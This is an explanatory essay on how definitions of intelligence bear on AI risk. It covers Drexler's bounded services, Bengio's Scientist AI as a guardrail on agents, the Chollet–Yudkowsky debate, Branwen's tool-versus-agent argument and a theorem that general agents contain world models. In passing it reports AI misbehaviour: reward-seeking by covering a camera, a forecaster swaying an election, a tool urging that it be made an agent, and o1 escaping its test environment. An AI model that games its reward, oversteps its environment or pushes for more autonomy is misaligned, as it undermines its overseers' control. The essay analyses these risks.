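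Turner's argument is a good objection to assuming that every trained system is a small version of AIXI, which calculates expected reward explicitly. It doesn't rule out that some systems would come to pursue reward. If a robot happened to press the button during training, the procedure would strengthen that behaviour too, and a system that can reason about how people evaluate it might find that such reasoning led to more reward.

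Turner's distinction would matter less for an agent with a very high Υ. A robot that had learned only to put rubbish in bins would score poorly, since few environments reward that. To score well, an agent must notice what earns reward in each new environment and adapt its behaviour, even when reward comes from covering a camera. As long as the rewards continued, it would act much like a reward-seeker, whatever its final goal was. But people could build a system that is superhuman at tasks they care about and much worse in arbitrary environments, and Turner's argument could still apply to it.

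## Definitions that separate understanding from the pursuit of goals

The argument that superintelligence would be dangerous starts from the premise that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Someone who defines intelligence as the ability to learn or explain can agree that machines will become far more intelligent than people without concluding that the machines will pursue goals of their own.

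### Superintelligence as a set of services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the standard definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. In 1966 I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and Bostrom's later definition is similar. Both describe what a machine can already do. We call an expert intelligent for this kind of competence, such as solving hard problems, but we call a child intelligent for learning quickly. If a drug stopped the expert from forming long-term memories, we would still call the expert intelligent.

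Learning and competence usually go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. They can pool the experience of many copies of a system, train a new version on it, and release that version as a fixed piece of software. This resembles Chollet's division between a learner and its skill program, but Drexler values the separation for control, because a fixed system can't drift after its developers have tested it.

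In his view, general intelligence is the ability to develop new abilities, and a service can provide that ability. A system that builds a translation program needn't modify itself or be able to translate. A large enough collection of such services could perform almost any task, although no single system in it could.

Translation is also Drexler's main example of a safe service that might be superintelligent. An excellent translator might need a deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its only job is to turn one text into another, and the job ends when the translation is finished. If developers optimise the translator for quality and efficiency, any effort it spends on acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown is waste. Drexler supports this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, arguing that if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, it can also go with a bounded task.

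A machine with a small goal may still pursue it without limit, like Bostrom's machine that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. Drexler's services avoid this problem because their time and resources are limited, as well as their results.

Drexler makes a good case that superhuman systems needn't have open-ended goals, but not that people will build only systems with bounded goals. He acknowledges that people will want systems that plan and act in the world, and that organisations using AI services may seek power themselves. He offers the services model both as a description of AI development and as a recommendation. The description has become less accurate, since the leading companies now also aim to build general-purpose agents.

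### An AI that explains but does not act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, distinguish intelligence from agency, the ability to change the world to achieve goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would have as much intelligence and as little agency as possible. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

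Suppose the fish in a river are dying, and the world model gives a probability of 0.7 to pollution from a factory and 0.3 to disease. Closing the factory would save the fish with a probability of 0.9 if the cause is pollution and 0.1 if it is disease. The inference machine outputs 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 when asked for the probability that closing the factory would work. AIXI would use such estimates to choose an action, but a Scientist AI only reports them.

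Bengio and colleagues expect their proposed Scientist AI to have no goals of its own because of how they would train it. It would learn to explain human behaviour rather than imitate it, since an imitator could pick up human motives such as self-preservation. Its training objective would have a single best solution and would not depend on the system's interactions with the world, so training would not reward it for influencing events.

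An election forecast shows why this independence matters. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win. Scored in bits, as earlier, an honest forecast of 50% has an average loss of 1 bit. If publishing a forecast of 90% for one candidate would discourage enough of the other's supporters from voting to make the forecast accurate, its average loss would be only about 0.47 bits. A system trained on the accuracy of its published forecasts could therefore learn to influence elections, even if nobody gave it a political aim.

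To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues would ask the system for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or can't affect anything. But such a forecast may be wrong about the real election once voters have read it.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that more computing power would make a Scientist AI safer, because training would bring it closer to the single best solution. This reasoning is more convincing for a system that reaches that solution than for a real neural network that only approximates it. They claim only that their safeguards reduce the risk that agency emerges.

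The system has three proposed uses: helping human scientists, helping researchers build more advanced AI safely, and checking the actions of AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm. If people set the limit at 1 in 1,000 and the estimate is 1 in 50, the guardrail would block the action. But the agent still chooses what to propose, so the combined system pursues goals even though the guardrail doesn't.

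### Intelligence as part of a situation

Separating intelligence from agency needn't slow progress. Drexler thinks that automated AI research could cause an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, without any single agent improving itself. Chollet denied in a 2017 essay that such an explosion was possible. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the essay and answers it point by point.

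Chollet treats intelligence as part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing, a culture and a particular set of problems. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, and points out that children who grow up in the wild don't acquire language. On this view, improving only the brain can't make an agent arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up one conveyor belt doesn't increase a factory's output. An AI that improved its own program would soon be limited by the rest of the system.

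Yudkowsky replies that nobody claims intelligence works independently of its environment, and that some minds cope with a much wider range of environments than others. He illustrates this with rules for predicting coin tosses:

- A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is ideal for one particular coin.
- Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias of any coin. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2).
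- A person can also notice that a sequence goes heads, tails, tails, over and over. Laplace's rule would only settle on a probability of 1/3 for heads.
- An ideal predictor using the universal prior could learn any pattern that a short program generates, given enough data.

Each of these predictors does well in more kinds of environment than the one before. People are likewise more general than octopuses, which is why people have walked on the Moon. Yudkowsky also objects that Chollet goes from "some experience is necessary" to "so much is necessary that progress must be slow". AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, surpassed all human players in three days.

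The reply succeeds against the argument from the definition. If intelligence belongs to a whole situation, a better program alone may not count as a more intelligent system, but it could still transform the world. Yudkowsky says of such a gap in abilities, "call it what you like".

The claim about bottlenecks doesn't depend on the definition, and it is harder to dismiss. Suppose AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but still had to wait for experiments. Research would go about 48 times faster if waiting took 2% of their original working time, but only about five times faster if it took 20%. MIRI's reply suggests a factor of 50 for a case like this, which implies very little waiting. Go is weak evidence for that, because a computer can play millions of games quickly, whereas a medical trial takes as long as the patients take to respond. Yudkowsky claims only that Chollet's arguments don't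 rule out an intelligence explosion, and that seems right.

### Whether agents outcompete tools

Even if developers can build superintelligent services or a Scientist AI, they may prefer agents. The writer Gwern Branwen makes this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A "tool AI" gives people information and leaves them to act on it, while an "agent AI" takes actions itself.

Part of his argument is economic. People would rather be taken to their destination than given good directions, and waiting for a person to approve each step takes time. If human approval accounts for half the delay in a financial trading system, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. People can also introduce mistakes. In a form of chess where people and programs play as teams, people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, opponents were increasingly winning by exploiting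 the human partner's mistakes, including misclicks.

Drexler accepts this argument for tactical decisions, whether in markets or on battlefields. He thinks it is much weaker for strategic decisions, where more is at stake, speed matters less, and people have time to evaluate advice. But checking advice requires skill, and Branwen warns that people lose this skill when they rely on a machine, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation. An organisation could therefore keep the formal power to decide while approving almost everything its AI recommends.

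Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to examine. Suppose a material melts at one of 1,024 temperatures. A system that chooses each test based on the last result can find the melting point in 10 tests, because each test halves the remaining possibilities. A system that tests temperatures in random order needs about 680 tests on average to test both the melting point and the temperature just below it.

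This advantage is real, but a system can get it without an open-ended goal. A fixed rule can choose the test that halves the possibilities, and Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions are enough to design experiments. Branwen's idea of agency is broad enough to include both a neural network that focuses on part of an image and a military drone that selects its own target. The danger argument is about systems much more like the drone.

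Branwen adds that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to only answer questions. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. The agent also has to survive while it learns, and it may not if the environment has permanent traps.

A tool can also recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the plan that makes the best use of its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. A person would still have to agree, but might do so if the tool's earlier plans had worked well.

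*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective also makes them behave more like agents. It cites OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests. This shows that a capable system may take steps nobody suggested. However, o1 was already taking actions on a computer, so this example is poor evidence that a system that only makes predictions would start to act.

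### What a general agent must know

Branwen argues that agency helps a system to understand the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that for a certain kind of general agent, understanding is a requirement. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can always see which state it is in, and every state is reachable from every other.
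- The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and it doesn't change over time. The agent has at least two actions.
- The agent follows a deterministic policy, so the same goal and history always lead to the same action.
- For every goal with up to n steps, where n is greater than 1, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. A step might be to reach a certain state next, or to reach it eventually, and a goal can offer a choice between several sequences of steps.

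If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then anyone who knows the agent's policy can calculate an estimate, P̂, that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, this gives the following limits:

| Steps in the longest goals (n) | Allowed shortfall (δ) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
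| 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

The last row shows that even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a button turns on a green light with an unknown probability, and the agent will press it 100 times. For a given number r, the agent can aim for "at most r green lights" or "more than r", and its actions show which goal it chose. A perfect agent aims for "more than r" when r is small and switches to "at most r" when r reaches the median number of green lights. If it switches at 70, the probability must be about 0.7.

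An agent whose goals depend only on the next state can choose the button more likely to produce a green light without knowing whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.49. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing useful about how large the probabilities are.

They also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on perfect reliability, though the test environment was very small.

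The theorem allows important gaps in an agent's knowledge. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the formula with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 gives an error bound of almost 0.015, so the agent might not know that the transition is possible. The theorem also doesn't cover environments where mistakes can be irreversible, because it requires every state to be reachable from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state and to less general agents.

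*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" for several things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a set of transition probabilities. They show that the agent's policy contains enough information to work these out, but not that the agent uses them to plan.

The theorem also doesn't prove the converse, that anything with an accurate world model must be an agent. A complete list of transition probabilities stored on a disk would be a perfect model, but it wouldn't act. The result is therefore consistent with a Scientist AI, though it counts against hopes of building a long-range, general agent that doesn't understand its environment.

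### From predictor to agent

A predictor need not be an agent, but a small change may be enough to turn it into one. In an essay that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes at length, Holden Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then displays the result, as Google Maps displays a route, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that the tool is safer because it has no aim of its own. But by his description, a programmer could make it an agent by changing only the second step.

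A system that answers questions about probability needs a small addition before it pursues a goal. Suppose a company wants a customer to sign a contract, and a predictor estimates that three possible emails have a 20%, 50% and 70% chance of getting a signature. A short program could request these estimates, send the email with the highest one, and repeat the process after each reply. The whole system would then pursue the goal of getting a signature, even though the predictor still has no goal.

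Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model can be used to find a good policy for any well-defined objective without further experience of the environment. The search can still take a lot of computation, as planning does in AIXI. Self-AIXI avoids some of that computation by predicting its own later actions.

Errors in the predictor also matter more when a program uses it to search for the best plan. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a 50% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates are wrong by up to 10 percentage points in either direction. The plan with the highest estimate will probably appear to have nearly a 60% chance, but it will succeed only half the time. A predictor that is good enough for ordinary questions may therefore work poorly as an agent, at least until its errors become small.

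A predictor of human behaviour may not need the search at all. Branwen was struck by how well GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, could imitate agents. If a program asks such a model what a skilled negotiator would do next and then does it, the strategy comes from the predictions. Bengio and colleagues would train a Scientist AI to explain people instead of imitating them, but they also want it to predict what dangerous agents would do. Someone could ask for those predictions and carry out the predicted actions.

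A definition can affect which systems people build. Developers who treat accurate explanation as intelligence have a reason to work on a Scientist AI, while those trying to raise Υ have a reason to build agents. Funders and regulators could also use the distinction to favour bounded services. But a definition can't determine how a finished system behaves, or stop users from connecting it to a program that acts on its answers.

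Υ doesn't apply to a predictor that chooses no actions, but the same predictor might score very highly with a short program that turns its predictions into actions. A safety test therefore has to cover the whole system that people will use, including any such program.
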